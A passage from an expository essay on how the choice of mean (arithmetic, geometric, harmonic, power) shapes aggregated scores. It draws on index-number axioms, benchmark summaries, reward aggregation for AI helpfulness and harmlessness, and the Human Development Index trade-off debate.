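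| Safety | sum | 0.620 | 0.804 | 0.712 | 0.682 |
| Safety | geometric | 0.622 | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.714 |

The geometric reward gives the highest social welfare on every task, on average 7.2% above the best alternative. But the paper defines social welfare as the geometric mean, so this comparison favours the model trained on that mean.

The model trained on the geometric mean has a higher average of $U$ and $L$ on all four tasks than the model trained to maximise that average. Its answers are also better, with a quality score of 0.980 against 0.609 on the safety questions. So the geometric reward worked better as a training signal in this experiment. This does not settle which mean ranks finished answers correctly, because the geometric reward would have been the better one to train on here even if the sum were the right objective.

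A comparison of individual responses, which does not depend on the choice of mean, supports the same conclusion. In 106 of the mathematics cases, the geometric reward's response was better on one score and at least as good on the other. The sum's response was better in this sense in 35 cases, and neither was in the other 196.

Zhu and colleagues did not train on the harmonic mean or the minimum, so their experiment cannot show that the geometric mean is better than either. They tested how sensitive the results were to the weights inside $U$ and $L$, but not to $p$. Human raters gave the trained model an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good answers, but they did not rate the model trained on the sum. The ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with social welfare. This supports the scores more than the choice of mean, since other means of the same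 two scores might correlate just as well.

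## What the tests for price indexes establish

Every month, statistical offices combine numbers in unlike units into a consumer price index, which expresses in one number how much prices have risen. Adding the price of a loaf to the price of a litre of petrol would make no sense, but the office can divide each good's new price by its old one, and an index is some average of these ratios. Economists have disagreed about the right average for well over a century. They list tests that an index should pass and work out which formulas pass them. Unlike a value score, every price comes with a quantity that shows how much it matters to buyers.

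In *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2021) repeats Eichhorn's proof that total spending cannot always equal the product of a price level that depends only on a year's prices and a quantity level that depends only on its quantities. If every price is 1, total spending is the sum of the quantities, so the quantity level must be proportional to that sum. Likewise, the price level must be proportional to the sum of the prices. But then swapping the quantities of two goods would leave the product of the levels unchanged, although it changes total spending whenever the goods differ in both price and quantity. Economists therefore usually compare one period with another instead of measuring each by itself.

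### Five indexes for two goods

Suppose a household buys only bread and coffee. In year 1 the price of bread doubles, and the household replaces some of its bread with coffee. In year 2 bread returns to its old price, but the household keeps buying the new mix.

| Year | Bread price | Loaves | Coffee price | Bags | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 60 |
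| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 50 |

The *Laspeyres* index is the cost of the old basket at the new prices divided by its cost at the old prices. From year 0 to year 1 it is 60/40, or 1.5. The *Paasche* index is the same ratio for the new basket, 60/50, or 1.2. The *Fisher* index is the geometric mean of these two, 1.342.

The *Jevons* index ignores quantities and takes the geometric mean of the price ratios with equal weights. The ratios are 2 and 1, so the index is 1.414. The *Törnqvist* index is also a geometric mean, but it weights each good by its average share of spending in the two years. Bread's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so its weight is 5/12 and the index is $2^{5/12}$, or 1.335.

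Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the lists of prices in the two years, $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the baskets, and $p \cdot q$ for the cost of basket $q$ at prices $p$. Let $r_i$ be the price ratio of good $i$, and let $s_i$ and $s_i'$ be its shares of spending in the first and second year. Then

$$P_L = \frac{p_1 \cdot q_0}{p_0 \cdot q_0} = \sum_i s_i r_i, \qquad P_P = \frac{p_1 \cdot q_1}{p_0 \cdot q_1} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i'/r_i}, \qquad P_F = \sqrt{P_L P_P},$$

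$$P_T = \prod_i r_i^{(s_i + s_i')/2}, \qquad P_J = \prod_i r_i^{1/n}.$$

The Laspeyres index is a weighted arithmetic mean of the price ratios, and the Paasche index is a weighted harmonic mean. Choosing between them means choosing both a mean and a set of weights.

### The tests that matter most

The *identity* test requires an index of 1 when no price has changed, even if quantities have. Laspeyres used it in 1871 to discredit a rival index that compared the average price per item bought. Prices are the same in year 0 and year 2, but the average price per item rises from 2.86 to 3.85 because the household buys more coffee in year 2.

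*Proportionality* is homogeneity applied to the new prices, so if they all double, the index doubles too. *Unit invariance* requires that the index stay the same if shops start selling coffee in half-size bags, which halves the price per bag and doubles the number of bags sold. This is the same freedom to choose each scale's unit that led to the product in the section on measurement scales.

*Time reversal* requires the index from year 1 back to year 0 to be the reciprocal of the index from year 0 to year 1. The Laspeyres index is 1.5 forwards and 0.833 backwards. The product is 1.25, so a return to the starting point would look like 25% inflation. The product for the Paasche index is 0.8. Pierson was so dismayed by how many common formulas failed this test that he proposed giving up index numbers in 1896.

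Time reversal also explains why the Fisher index uses a geometric mean. Swapping the two periods turns the Laspeyres index into $1/P_P$ and the Paasche index into $1/P_L$. If $m$ is a symmetric and homogeneous average of the two, the backward index is $m(1/P_P, 1/P_L) = m(P_L, P_P)/(P_L P_P)$. Time reversal requires this to equal $1/m(P_L, P_P)$, so $m^2 = P_L P_P$. The arithmetic mean of the two indexes fails the test, though only slightly here, since its values of 1.35 forwards and 0.75 backwards multiply to 1.0125 instead of 1.

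*Circularity* requires that a chain of comparisons agree with the direct one:

$$P(0 \to 2) = P(0 \to 1) \times P(1 \to 2).$$

The same requirement arises when a developer reports each model version's gain over the previous one, and someone multiplies these gains to compare the latest version with the first.

The Fisher index violates circularity because chaining it year by year can give a different result from comparing the first and last years directly. The direct index from year 0 to year 2 is 1, since no price differs between those years, but the two yearly indexes are 1.342 and 0.833, which multiply to 1.118. The Törnqvist chain ends at 1.110, while the Jevons chain ends at exactly 1. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call the gap between chained and direct indexes chain drift and trace it to prices and quantities that fluctuate with sales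 and seasons.

### Four tests that force the Fisher index

Diewert lists twenty tests and shows that only the Fisher index passes them all. They include all the tests above except circularity, as well as positivity, continuity, several invariance and monotonicity conditions, and the requirement that the index lie between the smallest and largest price ratios. The proof of uniqueness uses only four of them.

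These are positivity, time reversal and two more reversal tests. *Quantity reversal* requires that swapping the two baskets leave the price index unchanged, so that neither year's basket counts for more. *Price reversal* makes the same demand of the quantity index, which is the growth in total spending divided by the price index. Swapping the two lists of prices must not change it:

$$\frac{(p_1 \cdot q_1)/(p_0 \cdot q_0)}{P(p_0, p_1, q_0, q_1)} = \frac{(p_0 \cdot q_1)/(p_1 \cdot q_0)}{P(p_1, p_0, q_0, q_1)}.$$

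Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_1 \cdot q_0}{p_0 \cdot q_0} \times \frac{p_1 \cdot q_1}{p_0 \cdot q_1} = \frac{P(p_0, p_1, q_0, q_1)}{P(p_1, p_0, q_0, q_1)}.$$

The left side is the Laspeyres index times the Paasche index. On the right side, the denominator equals $P(p_1, p_0, q_1, q_0)$ by quantity reversal, and this equals $1/P(p_0, p_1, q_0, q_1)$ by time reversal. So the right side is the square of $P$. Since $P$ is positive, it is the positive square root of the left side, which is the Fisher index.

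The argument therefore depends mostly on the two swapping tests, both of which Diewert describes as controversial. Buyers choose quantities in response to prices, so pairing year 0's prices with year 1's basket may describe purchases that no household would make.

Funke and Voeller showed that *factor reversal* can replace price reversal. This test requires the formula to give the matching quantity index when prices and quantities are exchanged. The Fisher index passes because its quantity version is 1.118 in the example, and 1.342 times 1.118 is 1.5, the factor by which spending grew. But a good price index and a good quantity index only need to match each other, not have the same formula. Samuelson and Swamy make this point in a passage that Diewert and Shimizu quote.

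Counting passes and failures is not much help either. The Törnqvist index fails nine of the twenty tests and the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes fail only three, but those three include time reversal, which Diewert considers a severe failure. The count also depends on how many versions of the same idea the list includes.

### Circularity forces constant weights

The Fisher index passes twenty tests but not circularity. Konüs and Byushgens found in 1926 what happens if one insists on circularity instead. Suppose an index is positive and continuous, rises whenever a new price rises, and satisfies identity, proportionality, unit invariance and circularity. Then it must be

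$$P = \prod_i r_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are positive constants that sum to 1. This is a geometric mean of the price ratios with weights that never change. Diewert gives a proof in five steps.

1. Fix some reference year and let $f(p, q)$ be the index from that year to a year with prices $p$ and quantities $q$. By circularity, the index from year 1 to year 2 is $f(p_2, q_2)/f(p_1, q_1)$.
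2. If the two years have the same prices, identity makes this ratio 1 whatever the quantities are. So $f$ does not depend on quantities, and we can write the index as $c(p_2)/c(p_1)$.
3. By unit invariance, we can choose units in which every price in the first year is 1. The prices in the second year are then the price ratios $r$, so $c(p_1)/c(p_0) = c(r)/c(1, \dots, 1)$. With $h(p) = c(p)/c(1, \dots, 1)$, this becomes $h(p_0)\,h(r) = h(p_1)$. Since each new price is the old price times its ratio, $h(xy) = h(x)\,h(y)$ for all positive lists $x$ and $y$, where $xy$ multiplies them good by good.
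4. Let only the first price vary and keep the others at 1. The only positive, continuous solutions of the equation are then powers, $x_1^{\alpha_1}$. The same holds for every other good, and multiplying the results together gives $h(x) = \prod_i x_i^{\alpha_i}$.
5. Proportionality makes the exponents sum to 1, and monotonicity makes them positive.

Identity and circularity together remove quantities from the index, so its weights cannot depend on what people buy. If the index must also treat all goods alike, the weights must be equal, and only the Jevons index remains.

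Many statisticians reject constant weights. Equal weights give salt as much influence as housing, and other constant weights go out of date. In the example, bread's share of spending falls from a half to a third and then to a fifth. Irving Fisher argued in 1922 that comparing 1913 with 1914 needs one set of weights and comparing 1913 with 1915 needs another, so an index should fail circularity. Diewert takes the milder view that constant weights work well if spending shares hardly move, but badly if shares and prices both have strong, divergent trends.

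Unlike goods, criteria have no spending shares for the weights to follow, because nobody buys more helpfulness when honesty becomes scarce. A designer who has fixed the weights in advance therefore loses little by accepting circularity. But one who thinks honesty should count for more in dangerous answers would object, as Fisher did, that circularity requires constant weights.

### A looser reading of unit invariance

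Many statistical offices use an index that passes circularity and is not a geometric mean. The *Lowe* index uses the same basket $q^*$ for every year and divides its cost in one year by its cost in an earlier year, so the index from year 0 to year 1 is $(p_1 \cdot q^*)/(p_0 \cdot q^*)$. With a basket of ten loaves and four bags, the index is 1.5 from year 0 to year 1 and 0.667 from year 1 to year 2, which multiply to 1.

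The theorem seems to exclude the Lowe index because the index violates unit invariance. If shops sell coffee in half bags at 2.50 and the fixed basket still lists four units of coffee, the index from year 0 to year 1 becomes 50/30, or 1.667. But a competent statistical office would change the basket to eight half bags, which would return the index to 1.5. Diewert and Shimizu therefore argue that the Lowe index satisfies unit invariance in a practical sense, provided the formula can be adjusted sensibly to the new units. They admit that this generalised test is hard to define precisely. Samuelson and Swamy went further in 1974, arguing that unit invariance, properly understood, does not restrict the formula at all.

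As with weighted sums of scores, the objection disappears if the weights can change with the units, and circularity then no longer singles out the geometric mean. But the Lowe index ignores substitution. The household in the example bought less bread when bread became expensive, so the old basket overstates the rise in the household's cost of living.

### Other axioms favour the Törnqvist index

The twenty tests are for an index that is a function of prices and quantities. Diewert also gives seventeen axioms for an index that depends on prices and the amount spent on each good. With three or more goods, only the Törnqvist index satisfies all seventeen.

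The proof begins like the last one. An axiom requires circularity only while the spending figures stay fixed, so the index must be a geometric mean whose weights may depend on spending shares. Under another axiom, if only one good's price changes, the index may depend on that good's prices and shares but not on how spending divides among the other goods. Each good's weight therefore depends only on its own spending shares in the two years. Because the weights must sum to 1 and a good with no spending must have no influence, each weight is a mixture of those two shares in a fixed proportion. If the index must also treat the two years symmetrically, each weight is the simple average of the two shares.

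Henri Theil reached the same formula by a sampling argument. He imagined drawing a dollar at random from one year's spending, with each of the two years equally likely, and recording the logarithm of the price ratio of the good it bought. The expected value of this logarithm is the logarithm of the Törnqvist index.

The two lists of axioms disagree because one holds quantities fixed and the other holds spending fixed. When a price rises and quantities stay the same, spending on that good rises, which increases its weight. If the good had become much cheaper, the larger weight on its low price ratio can lower the Törnqvist index even though the price rose, so the index fails monotonicity. When spending is fixed, the weights don't change and the index passes. Neither list is obviously the right one. Diewert prefers the Fisher index on balance, partly because the Törnqvist index falls to zero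 if a new price falls to zero while quantities stay the same, but accepts that opinions can differ.

In ordinary data, the choice between the two formulas that treat both years evenly hardly matters. They give 1.342 and 1.335 in the example, even though one price doubled. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are much further apart, so deciding to treat the years evenly has more effect than choosing between the two formulas that do so.

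### O'Donnell's proper indexes

The productivity researcher Christopher O'Donnell requires an index to satisfy circularity. A *proper* index of output is the ratio $Q(q_1)/Q(q_0)$, where $Q$ is one fixed function that is non-negative, never falls when a quantity rises, and doubles when all quantities double. Such a ratio satisfies time reversal and circularity, along with O'Donnell's other axioms on monotonicity and proportionality. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, finds these axioms very reasonable but objects that they leave too many functions to choose from. Every power mean of the quantities meets them, and so does the minimum. O'Donnell calls the choice among such functions "generally a matter of taste".

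Diewert answers with a story about a prime minister who dislikes the latest inflation figure and asks the chief statistician for different weights. If the choice is a matter of taste, the statistician has no grounds to refuse. A developer whose only defence of an aggregation rule is that it satisfies a few mild axioms could face the same problem if somebody asks for weights that put another model first.

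O'Donnell suggests two functions for practical use. One adds up quantities, each valued at its average price over all periods. It treats the goods as perfect substitutes, and restating one country's prices in a smaller currency unit changes the comparison of outputs. The other is a geometric mean with average spending shares as weights. It avoids the currency problem, but it tends to zero whenever any quantity does, which is a problem when products appear and disappear.

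Diewert's preferred alternative uses Fisher indexes but chooses which periods to compare directly. It measures how much relative prices or relative quantities differ between each pair of periods, links the most similar pairs, and compares all other pairs by following the links. The resulting comparisons are consistent with one another, and periods with the same prices get the same price level. Diewert earlier wrote that the method was guaranteed to be free of chain drift, but now calls that claim too strong.

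The theorem of Konüs and Byushgens does not apply to methods of this kind, because their comparison of two periods can depend on data from other periods. Adding a new year's figures may therefore change the comparison between two old years, and it is unclear which version is right. Rescaling scores by the best and worst available answers has the same defect, since adding a bad answer D changed the order of A, B and C.

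### Scores relative to a baseline

Developers often report scores as multiples of a baseline system's scores. These ratios have the same form as price ratios, with the baseline in place of the earlier year. The table shows the averages of the three ratios for A, B and C when each answer in turn is the baseline.

| Baseline | Arithmetic: A | B | C | Order | Geometric: A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
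| A | 1.000 | 2.444 | 1.722 | B, C, A | 1.000 | 1.387 | 1.342 | B, C, A |
| B | 1.056 | 1.000 | 1.028 | A, C, B | 0.721 | 1.000 | 0.968 | B, C, A |
| C | 0.899 | 1.107 | 1.000 | B, C, A | 0.745 | 1.033 | 1.000 | B, C, A |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first when B is the baseline and last when A is the baseline. A developer who replaced A with B and then went back to A would record gains of 2.444 and 1.056, which multiply to an apparent improvement of 158%, even though the developer ended up with A again.

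For a list of scores $x$ and a baseline $b$, the two means are

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{x_i}{b_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \prod_i \left(\frac{x_i}{b_i}\right)^{w_i} = \frac{G(x)}{G(b)}.$$

In the arithmetic mean, the effective weight on a criterion is $w_i/b_i$, so the baseline affects how much a point on each criterion counts. Because A scores only 0.1 on harmlessness, using it as the baseline makes a point of harmlessness count nine times as much as a point of honesty. In the geometric mean, the baseline divides every result by the same number $G(b)$, so it cannot change the order.

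*How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) makes this argument for computer benchmarks, which time several programs on each machine. It concludes that the geometric mean is the correct way to summarise times relative to a reference machine. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* also recommends the geometric mean, with an example where whichever of two machines is the reference appears 5.05 times as fast as the other.

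Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith considered a machine faster if it finishes the same work in less time, and therefore argued that a summary should be proportional to total time. Smith used an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, with running times for three processors and weights for two programs.

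| | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, time | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2, time | 0.4 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y takes the longest to do the weighted work, but it ranks as the fastest by geometric mean. Fleming and Wallace themselves used these figures to show that one should add raw times when the total is meaningful, so the two sides disagree less than Smith's phrase suggests. Two computers can also have equal geometric means but very different total times. In another of Smith's examples, one computer takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds on two programs, for a total of 1,001 seconds, and the other takes 10 and 100, for a total of 110.

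Smith recommends adding up the raw times first and then dividing by the baseline's total, rather than taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios. This divides every machine's total by the same number, so the choice of baseline cannot affect the order. If we treat programs as goods, their running times as prices, and the workload as a fixed basket, Smith's method is a Lowe index. Fleming and Wallace instead recommend a geometric mean with constant weights. Both methods pass the circularity test.

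The dispute continued. Licea-Kane's *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf Composite Numbers* reports that a project group of the benchmarking organisation SPEC chose a weighted geometric mean for its composite graphics scores in May 1995. John's *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, written 14 years after Smith's paper, said that researchers still seemed unclear about which mean to use.

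Smith has the better argument for running times, because seconds spent on different programs can be added together. Scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness have no such natural total. If a designer can state how points on the three criteria compare, they should average the raw scores before dividing by the baseline, as Smith does. The ratio of A to B is then 0.633/0.600, or 1.056, and the ratio of B to A is its reciprocal, 0.947. If they can't compare the points, the geometric mean still gives a ranking that is the same for every baseline, but they have to choose its exponents without using the baseline.

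## The exchange rates a mean implies

Every mean implies an exchange rate between criteria, which is how much one score must rise to make up for a small drop in another. A designer can calculate this rate for any answer and decide whether it is acceptable, which is often easier than judging an axiom.

In a weighted power mean, raising score $x_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the result by about $\varepsilon\, w_j x_j^{p-1} M_p^{1-p}$. The same expression with $i$ in place of $j$ gives the effect of raising $x_i$. Dividing one by the other cancels the factor $M_p^{1-p}$, so one unit of score $j$ is worth

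$$\frac{w_j}{w_i}\left(\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right)^{1-p}$$

units of score $i$. The weights set the rate when the two scores are equal, and $p$ sets how fast the rate changes as they move apart. The table shows how many units of helpfulness one unit of harmlessness is worth in the running example, with equal weights.

| Answer | Helpfulness ÷ harmlessness | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
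| A | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.29 | 1 | 1.51 | 2.29 | 5.22 |

Under the minimum, the rate at A is infinite, because only harmlessness affects the result. For the exponential means, the rate depends on the difference between the scores instead of their ratio. With equal weights it is $e^{\beta(x_j - x_i)}$, so under the soft minimum with $\beta = -5$, a small gain in harmlessness at A counts about 55 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

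These rates hold only for small changes. Under the geometric mean, raising A's harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.2 makes up for a fall in helpfulness from 0.9 to 0.45. The fall is 4.5 times the rise, compared with 9 times for a small change. Under the harmonic mean, the same rise makes up for a fall from 0.9 to 0.16, which is 7.4 times the rise, compared with 81 times for a small change. A designer who finds 81 absurd should therefore check some larger trades before rejecting the harmonic mean.

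### From a judgement back to a mean

The formula also works in reverse. Let $R$ be the rate that the designer considers right at some answer. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln R = \ln\frac{w_j}{w_i} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j},$$

which is a straight line. Its height where the scores are equal gives the weights, and its slope gives $p$. With $n$ criteria there are $n - 1$ ratios of weights and one $p$ to find, so $n$ judgements are enough.

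Suppose that at B, where every score is 0.6, a designer would give up 0.02 of helpfulness for 0.01 more harmlessness, but only 0.01 of helpfulness for 0.01 more honesty. The weights must then be 1/4 for helpfulness, 1/4 for honesty and 1/2 for harmlessness. Suppose also that at an answer scoring (0.8, 0.8, 0.4), the designer would give up 0.03 of helpfulness for 0.01 more harmlessness. Then $3 = 2 \times 2^{1-p}$, so $p$ is about 0.415. With these weights and this $p$, B scores 0.600, C 0.528 and A 0.382.

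The estimate of $p$ is sensitive to small changes in the responses. If the last response had been 0.04 instead of 0.03, $p$ would have been 0, and if it had been 0.025, $p$ would have been 0.68. Asking about answers with less even scores helps. At A, where one score is nine times the other, overstating the rate by a third lowers the estimate of $p$ by only 0.13, compared with 0.415 at (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). Hundredths of a point are also hard to think about, so one can ask about larger trades instead and find the $p$ for which $w_i x_i^p + w_j x_j^p$ is the same before and after the trade.

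Further judgements can test the fit. A power mean's exchange rates depend only on the ratios between scores, so the rate at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) must again be 3. A designer who regards scores below 0.3 as dangerous, and would give up far more helpfulness to raise one, does not accept homogeneity and needs a different function $f$.

The extremes deserve a separate check because the formula sets values there that nobody chose. With $p = 0.415$, an answer with perfect helpfulness, perfect honesty and zero harmlessness scores 0.188, so it beats an answer that scores 0.18 on everything. If a completely harmful answer should never win, $p$ has to be zero or less. But then one unit of harmlessness is worth at least 4 units of helpfulness at (0.8, 0.8, 0.4), rather than the 3 the designer specified.

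Moving to $p = 0$ also makes the rule most sensitive near zero, where the scores are least reliable. With these weights, raising harmlessness from 0.001 to 0.002 makes up for a fall in helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.2, although no judge could reliably detect such a small gain in harmlessness. The designer may do better to keep $p = 0.415$ and exclude answers below some fixed level of harmlessness, but that cutoff is a separate rule and needs its own justification.

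### What a weight means

People usually choose weights by asking which criteria matter most. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, quote OECD guidance that recommends this, and argue that doing so misreads the formula. In a weighted sum, one score substitutes for another at the constant rate $w_j/w_i$, so choosing weights means choosing exchange rates.

An exchange rate depends on the units, whereas importance presumably does not. In their example, a fall of one percentage point in a country's protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. With GDP in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the index uses GDP per head and the rate is 100 euros per head, the ratio of the weights is 100. Nobody has changed their mind about nature in between. (The two rates agree only for a country of one million people, so switching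 to GDP per head also changes the trade-off for larger countries.)

Normalising the scores does not remove the problem, because the weight has to change again. If the index divides total GDP and GDP per head by the largest value of each in the example, 100 million euros of total GDP becomes 0.001, while 100 euros per head becomes about 0.003.

The same thing can happen with a judge's scores. Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 0.5 and helpfulness 0.25, but the judge scores almost every answer between 0.8 and 1 on harmlessness and uses the whole scale for helpfulness. Among those answers, harmlessness can change the total by at most 0.1 and helpfulness by at most 0.25, so harmlessness will decide fewer comparisons despite its larger weight. That may be right if the answers really are about equally safe, but the designer can't tell from the weights.

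Munda and Nardo go further and say that importance is incompatible with a weighted sum, which seems too strong. They define one criterion as more important than another if, given two unequal scores, it is better for that criterion to have the higher one. On a common scale, a weighted sum satisfies this condition if the more important criterion has the larger weight. But the condition can fail if somebody changes one of the scales without adjusting the weights.

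Their remedy for people who insist on importance weights is a rule that compares options pairwise by majority, with weighted criteria as the voters. Such rules ignore the size of the differences, and plain majority voting can produce cycles. For people who want a sum, they recommend the *trade-off method*. Take two options that differ on only two criteria and adjust one score until the options are equally good. This gives one equation,

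$$w_k x_k + w_t x_t = w_k x_k' + w_t x_t',$$

and $n - 1$ such equations, together with the requirement that the weights sum to 1, determine all the weights. The method never asks how important anything is. It is the fitting procedure above with $p$ fixed at 1, and it assumes that the scores are known without error.

In power means other than the arithmetic mean, $w_j/w_i$ is the exchange rate only where the scores are equal. In the geometric mean, a 1% rise in $x_j$ is also worth a rise of $w_j/w_i$ per cent in $x_i$, whatever the scores are.

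### The Human Development Index

The best-documented dispute about implied exchange rates concerns the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index. The programme's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global index rose by 0.001 in 2025, the slowest rise since the index began, excluding the pandemic years.

The index first converts life expectancy $L$, schooling $S$ and income per head $Y$ into components between 0 and 1:

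$$I_L = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}, \qquad I_S = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad I_Y = \frac{\ln Y - \ln Y_{\min}}{\ln Y_{\max} - \ln Y_{\min}}.$$

The logarithm makes an extra dollar count for less in a rich country. The 2010 revision replaced $(I_L + I_S + I_Y)/3$ with $(I_L I_S I_Y)^{1/3}$. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010), a background paper for UNDP, had proposed the change. UNDP said it wanted to end perfect substitution between the components and to stop changes in any of them from going unnoticed (quoted in Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). Anand points out that the geometric mean defeats the second aim when a component is zero, because it then stays at zero however the other two change.

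The axioms came afterwards. Zambrano (2013), in *An axiomatization of the human development index*, gives six for the new index:

1. *Monotonicity*: if all three achievements rise, so does the index.
2. *Independence*: if two countries are equal in one dimension, their common level there does not affect which ranks higher. This is separability, for levels above the lower bounds.
3. *Subsistence*: a country at the lower bound in any dimension ranks no higher than any other country.
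4. *Partial capabilities growth*: an extra year of life expectancy or schooling adds the same amount to its own component from any starting level, and so does an extra 1% of income.
5. *Scale*: if the three components are equal, the index is their common value.
6. *Aggregation symmetry*: swapping the values of the components does not change the index.

The fourth axiom produces the logarithm. Zambrano justifies it on the grounds that health and education are ends in themselves, while income is only a means. The old index follows from dropping Subsistence and strengthening Independence so that a given gain in one component always adds the same amount to the index.

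The harmonic mean of the same components satisfies all six axioms, although Zambrano's theorem states that only the geometric mean does. It shares the geometric mean's separability, symmetry and behaviour at zero. The proof wrongly treats the index itself as a product of three functions, one for each dimension. The first three axioms only concern which country ranks higher, so they can only show that the index ranks countries in the same order as such a product. The harmonic mean does this too, since the product of $e^{-1/I}$ over the three components gives the same ranking.

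Zambrano also mentions that the upper bounds don't affect the ranking under the new index, and this property would close the gap. Changing an upper bound changes the unit of that component, and the section on measurement scales showed that a ranking that stays the same when units are changed separately has to come from a product.

The switch hardly changed the ranking. Zambrano found a rank correlation of 0.9991 between the two versions on the 2010 data, and only four countries moved by more than five places. Liberia, with an income of $320 per person, fell from 155th to 162nd, and Belize and Comoros each fell six places. Cameroon, whose achievements were the most even of the four, rose six places.

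### The price of a year of life

The exchange rates changed much more. Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per head would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy, and published the figures on VoxEU. Under the new index, the amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

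The formula at the start of this section explains why. Under the arithmetic mean, a unit of the health component is worth one unit of the income component. Under the geometric mean it is worth $I_Y/I_L$ units. Converting the components back into years and dollars gives the price of a year:

$$\text{arithmetic: } Y\,\frac{\ln(Y_{\max}/Y_{\min})}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}, \qquad \text{geometric: } Y\,\frac{\ln(Y/Y_{\min})}{L - L_{\min}}.$$

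In 2010 the bounds were 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy, and $163 and $108,211 for income. With these bounds, the arithmetic mean implies a price of 10.3% of income for an extra year of life expectancy in every country. For Zimbabwe, with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of about 47, that would have been about $18. But Zimbabwe's income was barely above the lower bound, so its income component was only about 0.012, against 0.43 for health. The geometric mean multiplies the arithmetic price by the ratio of the income component to the health component, which lowers it to about 50 cents.

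The geometric mean makes the lowest component the most valuable. UNDP switched to it to stop income from making up for poor health at a constant rate. In most countries, however, income was the lower component, so the switch made each dollar worth more years of life. The dollar value of a year of life rose only where health was the lower component.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index, argued that its trade-offs did not matter and that calculating them was a mistake. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that perfect substitution is itself a claim about trade-offs, so anyone who objects to it cannot call trade-offs irrelevant, which seems decisive. Ravallion also denied that the price of an extra year fell only because of the weight on income. For Zimbabwe, both weights changed. Compared with the old formula using the same bounds, an extra year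 added about a third as much to the new index, and an extra dollar about twelve times as much.

Zambrano accepts part of the criticism but says that the logarithm of income explains more of the gap in this price between rich and poor countries than the geometric mean does. Ravallion's figures support this. The price of a year of life was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, and income was 460 times as high. With the logarithm and an arithmetic mean, the price would be proportional to income, so it would have varied 460-fold. The geometric mean added a factor of about 37. But the index already used the logarithm before 2010, so the logarithm can't explain why the price fell that year.

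The result for Zimbabwe also depends on the lower bound for income. UNDP chose $163 because it was the lowest income on record, recorded for Zimbabwe in 2008. A bound of $150 would have doubled the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy there, to about $1.04. Zambrano reports that small changes in the lower bounds have little effect on the trade-offs in practice, which is presumably true of most countries but not of Zimbabwe, the country that made the headlines. Ravallion, quoted by Anand, calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to leave last place through better health alone.

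Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean. His main objection to the new index, which differs from Ravallion's, is that it goes against the equal value of lives. An extra year of life adds less where people are poor or unschooled, whereas under the old index it added the same amount whatever the country's income. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that some complementarity between the dimensions reflects the importance of balanced development and does not undermine the priority of lives in poor countries.

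Part of Anand's objection depends on the scale used for the index. The logarithm of the new index ranks countries identically, but on that scale an extra year of life adds an amount that does not depend on income or schooling. The objection matters if someone adds up gains across countries or compares their sizes. If the index is used only to rank options, only the exchange rates matter, and Ravallion's criticism is the one to answer.

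### Chakravarty's alternative

Ravallion's proposed replacement is an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. In its simplest form it averages powers of the components,

$$\frac{I_L^r + I_S^r + I_Y^r}{3}, \qquad 0 < r < 1,$$

and $r = 1$ would give the old index. It ranks countries exactly as the power mean with $p = r$ does, so it allows imperfect substitution without letting one zero component decide the result.

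The monetary value of an extra year of life expectancy under this index depends on $r$ and on whether income enters as a logarithm. The table compares Zimbabwe with an imaginary country at the upper bounds for both income and life expectancy, using the 2010 bounds throughout.

| Rule | Income | Zimbabwe | Country at the upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | logarithm | $18 | $11,100 |
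| Geometric mean | logarithm | $0.50 | $11,100 |
| Chakravarty, $r = 1/2$ | logarithm | $3 | $11,100 |
| Chakravarty, $r = 1/2$ | dollars | $29 | $1,710 |

Changing the mean changes only the poor country's price, while dropping the logarithm brings the two countries' prices much closer together. If the objection is that the index values a year of life so differently in rich and poor countries, the fix would mostly have to come from changing how income enters the index rather than which mean it uses.

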